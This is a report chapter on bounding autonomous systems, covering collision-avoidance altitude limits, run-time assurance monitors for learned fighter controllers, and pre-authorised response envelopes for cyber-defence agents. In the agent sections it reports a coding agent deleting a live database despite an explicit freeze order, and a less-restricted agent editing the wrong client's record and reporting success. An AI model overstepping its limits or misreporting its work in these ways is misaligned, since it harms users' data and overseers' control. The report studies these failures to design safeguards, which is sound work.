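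The controller also had an automatic conflict alert, and asked the helicopter's crew about the jet about six seconds after the alert began. Controllers at the airport heard such alerts often, and the alert was audible in the background of 18 of this controller's transmissions in the 30 minutes before the accident. Homendy cites a study of 607 alerts at American facilities, which estimated that 81 to 87 per cent were nuisances. The altitude limit on TCAS was meant to avoid the same problem in the cockpit, so removing the limit altogether would be a poor remedy.

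The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. TCAS therefore could not have coordinated a manoeuvre between the two crews, even if the aircraft had been higher.

Wagner reports simulations of what newer equipment would have changed:

- With ACAS Xa, the jet's crew would have received the warning eight seconds earlier, but still no instruction, because ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS II.
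- With ACAS Xa and the limit lowered to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 per cent.
- With a development version of ACAS Xr, the system for helicopters, the risk fell by more than 50 per cent, with no change to the jet's TCAS.

These results are strong evidence that the limit is too high for the new system. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, so the benefit must come from instructions issued while the jet was still above 300 feet. But the simulations re-create one accident, and Wagner gives no figure for the needless instructions that a lower limit would cause on ordinary landings. Regulators need that figure to choose a new limit. The board made two recommendations to the FAA on the matter.

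Most of the political effort in 2026 went into a different remedy, which was to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. American rules already require most aircraft in controlled airspace to broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but they don't require ADS-B In, and the jet didn't have it. In September, the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the one on requiring ADS-B In (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*).

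Congressional negotiators agreed on an ADS-B In requirement in November but were still discussing the military provisions, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). In December they reached a deal on the whole bill, the ROTOR Act, with a 2031 date for ADS-B In, according to *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026). *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) adds that the requirement would cover every aircraft that must broadcast its position, including military ones.

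ADS-B In would show crews more of the traffic around them and could help them find it sooner. Automated instructions for landing crews to climb would still require the FAA to change the altitude limit.

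## Learned flight control inside a verified safety monitor

Researchers could check the small neural networks made for ACAS Xu over whole ranges of inputs, but simulated flights still ended in collisions. A program that has learned to fly a fighter in combat faces far more situations, and nobody has a practical way to prove that it will handle all of them safely. Engineers can still let it fly by using run-time assurance. They thoroughly verify a simple monitor, leave the learned controller unverified, and have the monitor override the controller before it crosses a limit. Auto GCAS is an early example, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller.

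### Mock dogfights in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. In December 2022 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, put machine-learned programs, or agents, in control of it under a project called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). Less than three years earlier, the project's algorithms had flown only simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A's first opponents were also simulated. In September 2023 it flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first such test at dogfighting range.

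The jet's system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s, long before the agents, and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said things still look bad for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve. The school upgraded the jet's computers in 2022 to run the agents but did not change the trips. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

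The trips keep an experiment within a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft could survive. Planners set further limits before take-off. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a neural network that flies in formation, limits the test to two aircraft and no adversary. The testers plan every scenario beforehand and try it in simulation, and a safety pilot monitors the network's aircraft, ready to take control at any time.

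Because safety did not depend on the agents, engineers could change them quickly. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). They sometimes revised the flight control software within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024). AFRL, which flew its own agents in the same jet, could update an agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours.

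Some of the rules were weaker because they relied on the agents' training. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team trained and tested the agents to avoid collisions, obey the training rules for mock combat and keep a clear line of fire. Unless a trip also covers a learned rule, only the safety pilot can stop an agent from breaking it. The school's commandant told The Debrief that the agents never violated the training rules. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to show that violations are rare.

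The safety pilots could disconnect the agent at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision. That would have been too late to start judging the situation, so a safety pilot had to recognise a bad approach several seconds earlier.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, thought people were too slow for the fight itself. He said that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, and that someone who tries to intervene is "going to lose". DARPA did not announce who won the dogfights, and its programme manager told Breaking Defense that asking who won didn't capture the nuance of the testing. The public results therefore don't show how much the limits reduced the agents' performance in combat.

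### Simplex and the parts of a monitor

The idea of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one comes from the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and the aerospace version to the computer scientist Lui Sha in 2001. Sha called the approach "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

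Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast but unproven program sorts the list, and a simple program checks the result before anyone uses it. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. The final list is always right, but it may arrive late if the fast program fails.

An aircraft is harder to protect because a bad manoeuvre can't be undone. The monitor has to act before the damage is done, and the backup controller has to work from whatever position, speed and attitude the learned controller has left the aircraft in.

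ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the idea into a design for aircraft. The standards body wrote it mainly for drones. Around the unverified controller it places four parts:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data and would reject, for example, a compass heading above 360 degrees;
- a safety monitor, which watches the controller's commands, the aircraft's behaviour or both;
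- one or more backup controllers;
- a switch, which passes on the commands of exactly one controller at a time.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these parts need the same level of assurance that the complex controller would otherwise need for its job. This is practical only because the parts are simpler than the controller.

The standard uses two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and the system has failed if it does. The backup takes over at the inner one, which leaves the space between them for recovery. An aircraft might never reach the inner boundary, or it might cross it, recover and return to the learned controller. It might also stay under backup control indefinitely, which is safe but may leave its task unfinished.

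A monitor protects the aircraft only where it can detect a problem and a backup can deal with it. Suppose a drone's monitor can detect a failing battery anywhere, but the backup has landing sites only within 5 kilometres of base. At 8 kilometres, the monitor can report the failure, but the backup can't deal with it. The designer must add landing sites or keep the drone within 5 kilometres of base, because the standard forbids using the system outside the area that both parts cover.

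### The safe set

An aircraft can be within all its limits when a crash is already unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading towards a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can stop it in time.

Their survey therefore separates the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the limits now, from the smaller safe set. A state here means everything that matters for the motion, such as position and speed. A state *x* is in the safe set if

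*the state reached after t seconds of backup control, starting from x, obeys the limits for every t ≥ 0*

The backup can then keep the system inside the safe set forever. The monitor lets a command through only if the system will still be in the safe set after carrying it out. This check doesn't depend on how the learned controller chose the command, so engineers can replace that controller without verifying the monitor again.

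The monitor can't simulate the backup forever, but it can simulate it for a fixed time and check that the system stays within its limits and ends in a state it can maintain. For a car, that means standing still. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its designers might choose a level circle over empty ground.

### A drone and a fence

Take a drone that flies straight at a fence at 20 m/s. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and half a second passes before the braking starts. The distance it needs is

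*speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)*

which comes to 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The monitor must start the recovery while the fence is still at least 50 metres away.

A tailwind, a heavy load or a weak battery could reduce the drone's braking. If the designer can guarantee only 3 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 10 + 66.7 = 76.7 metres. In a corridor 500 metres wide with a fence on each side, the strip where the drone may fly at full speed towards either fence narrows from 400 metres to about 347.

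| Speed | Guaranteed braking | Delay | Possible error in position | Distance needed | Room at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | none | 50 m | 400 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 1 s | none | 60 m | 380 m |
| 20 m/s | 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | none | 76.7 m | 347 m |
| 20 m/s | 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 5 m | 81.7 m | 337 m |
| 10 m/s | 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | none | 21.7 m | 457 m |

Because of this uncertainty, the drone must leave more space or fly more slowly, as the last row shows. This applies on every flight, including calm days with a full battery when it could easily brake at 5 m/s². How much this limits the drone also depends on where it works. In a corridor 150 metres wide, the weaker guarantee would reduce the room for full-speed flight from 50 metres to nothing. Designers can recover some of the lost space or speed by reducing the uncertainty, for instance by having the drone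 measure the wind in flight and recalculate the distance.

### Switching to the backup or correcting the command

When a Simplex monitor switches, it gives the backup full control. If the drone approaches the fence at a slant, the backup brakes it to a halt, although only its motion towards the fence was dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues add that a switch can be rough on passengers and machinery. The monitor can also chatter, or switch back and forth many times a minute, if the backup slows the drone and the monitor then returns control to the learned controller, which speeds up again. A designer can prevent this with a latch, which keeps the backup in charge until a separate release condition is met.

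The alternative is to correct each command as little as possible. The filter searches for

*the command closest to the one requested that still keeps the system in the safe set*

and passes that on. Reinforcement-learning researchers, whose programs learn by trial and error from rewards, often call a mechanism of either kind a shield.

Many correcting filters use a control barrier function. This is a number *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands for which

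*rate of change of h ≥ −α × h*

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more and more slowly as it runs out.

For the drone, the simplest choice of *h* is the distance to the fence. With α at 0.25 per second, the drone may approach at 20 m/s from 80 metres away, at 10 m/s from 40 metres and at 5 m/s from 20 metres. It never has to brake harder than 5 m/s², and the barrier doesn't limit its speed along the fence. But at 20 m/s it has to start slowing down at 80 metres, whereas a switch that acted without delay could start braking at 40. A barrier based on stopping distance could also let the drone brake later, but it would need an accurate value for how hard the drone can brake.

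Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a filter of this family on the X-62A in September 2024. Their version avoids the search for the closest command, which takes a lot of computing for an aircraft, and blends two commands:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)*

Here *h* is the margin left and β sets how early the backup starts to contribute. If β is 1 and the margin is in seconds, the backup supplies 5 per cent of the command with 3 seconds left, 37 per cent with 1 second left and, as the proof of safety requires, all of it at the edge.

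The backup was a level half-turn, which takes the jet away from a fence without changing its height. At 200 m/s, the turn has a radius of about 1.05 kilometres at 4 g and about 2.35 kilometres at 2 g. One bound can therefore affect another, since lowering the g-force limit to protect the pilot would force the jet to turn away from the fence much sooner.

A human pilot flew the tests and tried to break the limits. The filter completed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly above and below that range. In the g-force test, the filter never commanded more than the 4 g limit, but the measured force exceeded it by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a lag. This was harmless here, but if 4 g had been the force at which a wing breaks, the designers would have needed to set the filter's limit lower.

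These flights are good evidence that the method works on a real fighter, but weaker evidence that it works with learned controllers, which may press against a limit in ways no pilot would think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter around a neural network that flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, but only in simulation.

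### What a monitor costs a learned controller

Hobbs and colleagues suggest several ways to measure how much a monitor interferes. Engineers can count how often it acts, measure how far it changes the commands, check how close to the limit it waits before acting, and compare the sizes of the safe sets that different designs allow.

A monitor has a further drawback when the controller is a learned one, because it can change what the controller learns. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to study this effect in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The researchers varied the learning algorithm, the type of monitor and what the agent learned from an intervention,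 and repeated each combination with ten random starting points. They then tested every finished agent 100 times, with the monitor on and with it off.

The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm and one switching monitor. Some agents received a small penalty during training whenever the monitor intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
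|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

The agents in the third row depended on the monitor. They had learned to dock while it controlled their speed, and most of them failed without it. In two dimensions, a penalty reduced this dependence but also lowered the success rate with the monitor on. In three dimensions, it improved both figures. Results also varied considerably between random starting points, so a team that trains a single agent can't assume it will work without the monitor.

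The agents that performed most reliably overall were trained without a monitor and lost points for breaking a limit. That works in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a monitor with a penalty. They also found that switching monitors produced better agents than correcting monitors, probably because a switching monitor intervenes only at the last moment and lets the agent explore more. The gentler correcting monitor that suits a pilot may therefore be worse for training an agent.

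Dependence matters even if the monitor always stays on, because the backup can fail whenever the monitor activates it. The dependent agents succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the monitor on, but they used it constantly. If a backup fails once in 1,000 activations, an agent that needs it on one flight in 100 would average one failure per 100,000 flights, while an agent that needs it ten times per flight would average one per 100 flights. ASTM likewise tells designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex controller.

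In a newer experiment, reported in *Learning When to Act* (2026), a monitor improved performance. The controllers chose each command and how long to wait before sending the next one. Longer waits save communication. When the researchers removed the monitor and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a four-rotor drone. By one of the paper's measures, the cart also strayed about twice as far from its target, and the drone about three times as far. *Learning When to Act* suggests that the monitor kept the controllers to workable strategies during training and gave them a minimum level of safety afterwards.

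This conflicts with the ablation study less than it seems to. Hamilton and colleagues wanted agents that could manage without the monitor, and the best of them still had a penalty for unsafe behaviour when the monitor was gone. *Learning When to Act* removed the monitor and the penalty together, so its result can't show how much of the benefit came from each. Hamilton and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the field. When they tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning methods, they found unfair comparisons, such as easier starting conditions for the safe agents. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared after they corrected these.

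A monitor can also override the learned program so often that the learning adds very little. In another version of the 2026 experiment, the researchers fixed the waiting time and let the program learn only the command. On the pendulum, the monitor then overrode the program on 80.6 per cent of steps. The resulting system was presumably safe, but it was in effect a conventional controller.

Correcting filters can get stuck in a different way. If a drone's destination lies directly behind a wide building, the learned controller may keep commanding forward flight while the filter keeps removing the forward motion. Because the controller never commands sideways motion, the drone hovers in front of the wall until its battery runs low, even though every correction follows the filter's rule. Getting round the building requires planning a route, which a monitor simple enough to verify usually doesn't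 do. A designer could add a time limit after which the drone turns back, which would save the drone but not complete the flight.

### When the guarantee fails

The mathematical proof guarantees that the system will stay within its limits if the model of its motion is correct, the sensors are accurate and the limits are right. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model.

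In the fence example, suppose the monitor assumes the drone can brake at 5 m/s², but it can manage only 3 m/s². The monitor triggers braking 50 metres from the fence. The drone covers 10 metres before the braking starts, crosses the fence at 12.6 m/s and stops 26.7 metres beyond it. The monitor worked as designed, and it had no indication of the problem until braking began.

Designers deliberately simplify a monitor's model so that it can calculate quickly. Singletary and colleagues used one that treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out the wind. The usual remedy is to calculate a range of possible motions and require all of them to be safe. This restores the guarantee as long as the aircraft's actual motion stays within that range, but it leaves the aircraft less room to fly, as the weaker braking did.

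The simulation inside the monitor can also be wrong, because it checks the backup's path only at separate moments and may miss an obstacle between them. A drone at 20 m/s moves 10 metres in half a second, so a simulation that checks the path at half-second intervals could miss a mast 2 metres wide. Checking at shorter intervals solves this but needs more computing power.

Bad sensor data can make the backup itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation system might make Auto GCAS roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Under F3269, the monitor and the backup therefore receive only data that have passed the input manager's checks. Those checks can catch an impossible heading, or a position that jumps by a kilometre in a second. But a position that drifts slowly by 30 metres may look consistent, and that error is enough to use up most of the braking distance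 for the drone in the corridor.

The limits can be wrong even when the monitor enforces them perfectly. In the docking task, the monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. With the values that Hamilton and colleagues give, it allowed 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, where anything above 0.2 m/s counted as a crash, so an agent could obey the monitor and still crash. In a simulator, a crash loses the agent a few points, and the error is easy to find because somebody wrote down both numbers. A missing limit is harder to notice. For example, a geofence that keeps a drone inside one field doesn't protect a person who walks into that field.

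### Tests since ACE

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argued that flying the X-62A test bed took too much time and money for an Air Force that planned more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft. It also objected that the X-62A's tests did not yet include real sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. Another programme, VENOM, was to use F-16s in their operational configuration instead.

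The X-62A has since gained a real sensor, an infrared pod. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that agents used live data from the pod to steer the jet towards an airborne target in April 2026, in tests called HAVE HEAT. Lockheed Martin, which made the pod and the agent, reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). It doesn't report the number of failed attempts, so the count doesn't give a success rate.

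Monitoring is harder with real sensors. In earlier tests, a computer could supply a simulated target's exact position, but an infrared pod can lose a target or report the wrong position. If the monitor relied on the same pod as the agent to keep the two jets apart, one bad reading could cause errors in both. A separate source, such as a radio link that reports the T-38's own position, would avoid that.

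Lockheed Martin had earlier tested an agent that evades missiles. The Aviationist (2026) reports more than 100 test points, with software updates within hours and pilots aboard who could disconnect the agent. Students at the school also tested algorithms that check whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. Such a check could show that the model is wrong before the aircraft gets near a limit.

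Kohler says a parallel set of tests in April 2026, HAVE HOLIDAYS, included "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from violating limits set by its users. With such rules, a commander could draw a new boundary for each mission. But the person setting the boundary might not be an engineer who knows how much room the backup needs, so the software would have to reject any boundary the aircraft can't stay within.

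The Air Force is now adding a radar, more computing power and data links to the X-62A. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing*, Kohler presents the jet's 30 years of onboard safety protections as a reason to keep using it for such work. The last step in those protections is to hand control to a pilot aboard. An uncrewed fighter has no such pilot, so its backup controller will have to bring it to a state it can hold on its own, such as circling in empty airspace, but in combat there may be nowhere safe to circle.

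## Pre-authorised responses in cyber defence and software agents

A defender can usually disconnect a computer from its network and reconnect it later, whereas an uncrewed fighter may have nowhere safe to circle. This makes it easier to let security software act without asking. Disconnecting a computer may still interrupt urgent work, so people have to decide beforehand which actions the software may take.

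### Why some responses cannot wait

An intruder who steals a password or infects a laptop usually tries to move on to other machines. Security companies call the time between first access and that move the breakout time. One of them, CrowdStrike, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds, according to TechFinitive's *CrowdStrike’s 2026 Global Threat Report*. A competitor, ReliaQuest, found an average of 34 minutes among its customers, 29 per cent quicker than in 2024. Its fastest case took four minutes, and the quickest theft of data took six, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports. Both companies sell security services, so they have an interest in making attacks sound fast, but their averages are close.

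Attackers now also use AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to many such incidents at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that the agents use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and on a larger scale. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA wants organisations to contain intrusions faster and to arrange "advance authorization".

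Suppose software detects an average intrusion 8 minutes after it begins, which leaves 21 minutes before the intruder spreads. An analyst on call at night who takes 10 minutes to answer, 10 to investigate and 5 to get approval and act will be 4 minutes late. Against the fastest intrusion, no analyst would respond in time. The deadline is less strict than for a ship under missile attack, because isolating machines after the intruder has spread still limits the damage. But there will be more machines to clean, and some data may already be gone.

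Ghanem gives three examples of responses that can't wait for a person. Software may have to limit logins when someone is trying thousands of stolen passwords, divert a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a service, or isolate a machine that is sending data to an intruder.

### The action envelope

Ghanem proposes handling such cases with a pre-authorised action envelope. An accountable person chooses in advance which kinds of action need no approval and sets limits on each. An action qualifies only if the organisation can undo it soon enough to tolerate a mistake.

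The machine takes actions inside the envelope immediately, and people audit a sample of them afterwards. Actions outside the envelope need prior approval, even when there is no time to get it, so the organisation accepts that it will sometimes miss an intervention.

The bounds can be specific. Software might block suspicious internet addresses, but only for an hour each and only up to a set number. It may isolate a machine that people depend on only if somebody has tested a way to restore it automatically. A supervisor can veto or halt actions as they happen. Only people may widen these bounds, disable a security control or decide to retrain the detection model.

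Ghanem prefers audits to individual approvals when there are many actions, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop checking them properly. Ghanem predicts that careful sampling would catch more errors, but reports no experiment. Sampling leaves most individual mistakes in place. If software takes 500 actions a day and 10 are wrong, an audit of 50 will find one on average. Over a few weeks, these audits reveal the error rate, but the other nine people affected each day have to wait for the restriction to expire or call the help desk.

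The paper's detailed rules are looser than the principle because they also let a machine take an urgent action that nobody can quickly undo, provided an independent check can verify it. An organisation that wants reversibility to be a firm bound would have to remove that option.

### A stolen account at a hospital

In a made-up case, a nurse's account logs in at 2 a.m. from an unfamiliar laptop and begins opening patient records from all over the hospital. The nurse may be asleep at home while an intruder uses the password. The nurse may also be covering several wards with a borrowed laptop. The hospital could divide the possible responses like this:

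| Response | How it ends | Harm if the nurse is really at work | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session and require a new login with a code from the nurse's phone | The nurse logs in | About a minute's delay | Inside |
| Limit the account to 20 records an hour | Expires after an hour | Slows work on several wards | Inside |
| Isolate the laptop | Tested automatic restoration after an hour | The nurse has to find another computer | Inside |
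| Suspend the account | The help desk restores it | The nurse can't read charts or record doses | Outside, needs approval |
| Isolate the server that holds medication records | Staff check and reconnect it | Every ward has to work on paper | Outside, needs approval |
| Delete the account and wipe the laptop | Nobody can fully undo it | Permanent loss of data | Unavailable to the software |

Whether an action is reversible depends on the organisation as well as the software. Suspending or restoring an account takes one command, but the hospital keeps suspension outside the envelope because its help desk closes at night, so a mistaken suspension might last until morning. If staff could restore access within two minutes at any hour, suspension might qualify.

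If the nurse needs a chart to check for an allergy before giving a drug, even a ten-minute lockout can cause an injury that restoring the account won't undo. Ghanem's test partly covers this, since it includes how long the organisation can tolerate the action. But that time might range from an hour in an office to barely a minute in an intensive care unit. Ghanem says the framework would need a separate treatment of consequences before being applied to physical systems, where effects are often irreversible. A hospital's records system is close to that case. One safeguard would be emergency access that opens one patient's chart at a time and alerts the security team at each use.

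Expiry causes the opposite problem. If nobody has examined the case when a restriction ends, an intruder who still has working credentials can carry on. The one-hour limits in the table work only because the analyst in the earlier example needs 25 minutes, so the automatic response lasts long enough for the analyst to decide.

False alarms are another reason to begin with mild responses. If 5,000 employees each log in ten times a day and the software wrongly suspects one login in 10,000, there will be five false alarms a day, while the hospital might have only one stolen account a month. Five new logins would take staff about five minutes a day, but with five half-hour suspensions they would lose two and a half hours. The software could therefore ask for a new login on weak evidence and isolate the laptop only if something else also looks wrong.

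### When an antivirus program disabled its own computers

On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee sent out an antivirus update that wrongly flagged an essential Windows file, svchost.exe, as a virus. On computers running a common version of Windows XP, the antivirus program removed or quarantined the file. Many of these computers then restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and turned away emergency patients who did not have serious injuries.

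Users had authorised the antivirus program to remove any file that matched the description of a virus, and it did. Quarantining a single file is normally easy to reverse, but computers needed this file for the network connection that administrators would have used to send the repair, so administrators often had to fix computers one at a time. McAfee withdrew the faulty update within hours, but this did not repair computers that had already lost the file.

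Testing the restoration procedure on one computer of each type would have exposed this problem, as would a staged release. A hospital with 4,000 computers could install each update on 40 of them and wait an hour before installing it on the rest. When the virus is real, this delays protection of the other 3,960 by an hour. Ghanem recommends a similar procedure for automatically written software patches, with a small first group and automatic rollback.

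### Attackers who trigger the defence

Attackers can also provoke unneeded interventions. If a login system locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows the user name can lock out its owner. Each lockout may be brief and reversible, but an attacker who locks 3,000 hospital accounts could shut down much of the hospital. The limits set in advance therefore need to cover the total effect of automated actions as well as each action.

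The hospital might let its software isolate up to 20 laptops an hour, after which it must stop and call a person. In a real attack on 200 laptops, that cap would leave 180 connected. A milder response can have a higher cap, since the hospital could require thousands of new logins without stopping work for long. It could also slow down repeated password attempts instead of locking the account, so that an attacker gains little from repeated attempts.

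Ghanem accounts for this danger by asking whether an adversary can shape the information on which the machine acts. If so, and if there is no independent check, the rules allow the machine only to advise. But they also allow automatic action when a response is urgent and reversible. Both rules can apply to isolating a laptop because a learned detector finds its behaviour unusual. A second source of evidence would help in such cases. For the nurse's account, the software could check the door records to see whether the nurse had entered the hospital. An attacker who knows only the nurse's password can't easily change those records.

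### Keeping an AI agent inside its bounds

An AI agent that carries out these responses needs bounds it cannot overrule. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, argues that prompts need enforceable controls around them because language models can disregard instructions. These controls should also stop an agent from gaining permissions by passing a task to another agent.

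Ghanem describes how, in 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit order to freeze all changes. The data could be recovered from a stored snapshot. The agent's supplier then separated development data from live data, improved rollback and added a planning-only mode. The freeze had been an instruction that the agent could ignore, but with the data separated, an agent working on development data can no longer reach the live database.

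CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents in May with the US National Security Agency and cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to CyberScoop, the guidance makes system designers, never the agent, responsible for deciding which actions need a person's approval. TechInformed reports that these should include actions that are difficult to reverse, such as deleting critical records, and that a request to delete logs should wait for human review.

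Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends giving each agent only the credentials its task requires, for a short time if possible. At the hospital, the response agent's credentials could let it restrict an account but not delete one. This would limit the damage a mistaken agent could do, though it could still restrict the wrong account.

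### When limits make an agent more useful

Sohail and Haider's business agent completed 23 of 25 tasks with its checks on and 17 with them off, although limits usually reduce performance somewhat. Each permitted operation has a typed action contract that lists the information the operation needs, who may use it, how to check the request and which part of the business application will carry it out. The system shows the model only the operations open to the current user. If the model tries to create a client record without a required e-mail address, the system identifies the missing field and changes nothing.

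Sohail and Haider compared the full system with a version that had three safeguards switched off: the permission filter, the checks on requests and human confirmation. The application's own security checks stayed on in both. They used industry benchmarks for a baseline of manual work. A routine action took about 81 seconds by hand, 6 seconds with all safeguards and 4.5 seconds with the three switched off.

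The less restricted version made two unsafe changes, both to the wrong client's data. In one test, a user asked it to update John's phone number. There were three clients named John, and it picked one and reported success. The application's permission checks could not catch this mistake, because the user was allowed to edit any of the three. The full system listed the three clients and asked which one the user meant.

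Five of the six extra completions came on tasks where the full system could stop for a person to choose the client or approve the plan. Three of the five involved ambiguous names and two involved several steps. The sixth was on a routine task. People intervened in 8 of the full system's 25 trials and in none of the less restricted version's. Specific error messages mainly saved time. Both versions eventually completed every task that began with missing information, but the less restricted one needed more attempts.

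Confirmation may have improved results on tasks with several steps simply by making the model wait between steps. Without it, the model sent the steps in rapid succession, and all those tasks failed. If a later step needed the result of an earlier one, a program that waited for each step to finish might have worked as well as a person's approval.

Limits are most likely to improve usefulness when they exclude actions that would have failed anyway and the agent can learn from a refusal in time to try again. A check that rejects a misspelt machine name meets both conditions. It takes a fraction of a second and can keep a defensive agent from isolating the wrong computer. A rule against isolating the medication server, however, might block the right action. The agent learns no better way to protect the server from the refusal, and the intruder can keep working while someone wakes the on-call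 manager.

The evidence is also narrow. Sohail and Haider tested one application with six contracts, in a staging environment, and ran each task once per condition. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model far behind those of late 2026. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes for the checks to correct, which would reduce the gain. They have not yet switched off one safeguard at a time, so each one's contribution is unknown. One badly written contract also rejected five valid requests in a row until they corrected it.

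### Trials and plans for automated defenders

Ghanem discusses the two best-known trials of automated cyber defence, both DARPA contests. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, machines found, exploited and patched software flaws within seconds, with no human help. The winning machine then finished last in a contest against human teams. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, autonomous systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched most of them. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and patched 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

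These results are good evidence that machines can find and repair flaws unaided. They are much weaker evidence that machines can respond well to a live intrusion, where the software must distinguish an attacker from, for example, a nurse using a borrowed laptop. A failed patch in the 2025 contest lost points but did not lock anyone out of a hospital system, so the figures don't measure how often an automated defender would interrupt legitimate work.

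That risk is one reason defenders automate more cautiously than attackers. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the centre, repeats a saying that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. Defenders need not only a method that works but also the consent of people whose systems might stop. *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Chismon's warning that defenders who copy attackers' automation risk "breaking things". The advice is to identify the lowest-risk actions and automate those first.

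The NCSC has gone further than that first step by proposing a national system called Cyber Shield. Some of its agents would look for weaknesses, and others would defend against threats in real time. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, they would work nationally but remain under the control of individual organisations. A hospital could then keep its medication server outside the envelope even if a bank allowed the same agents to isolate its servers immediately. The plan also requires reliable, explainable AI that organisations can trust on live systems, which neither DARPA contest tested.

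## How British defence guidance uses bounds in the case for safety

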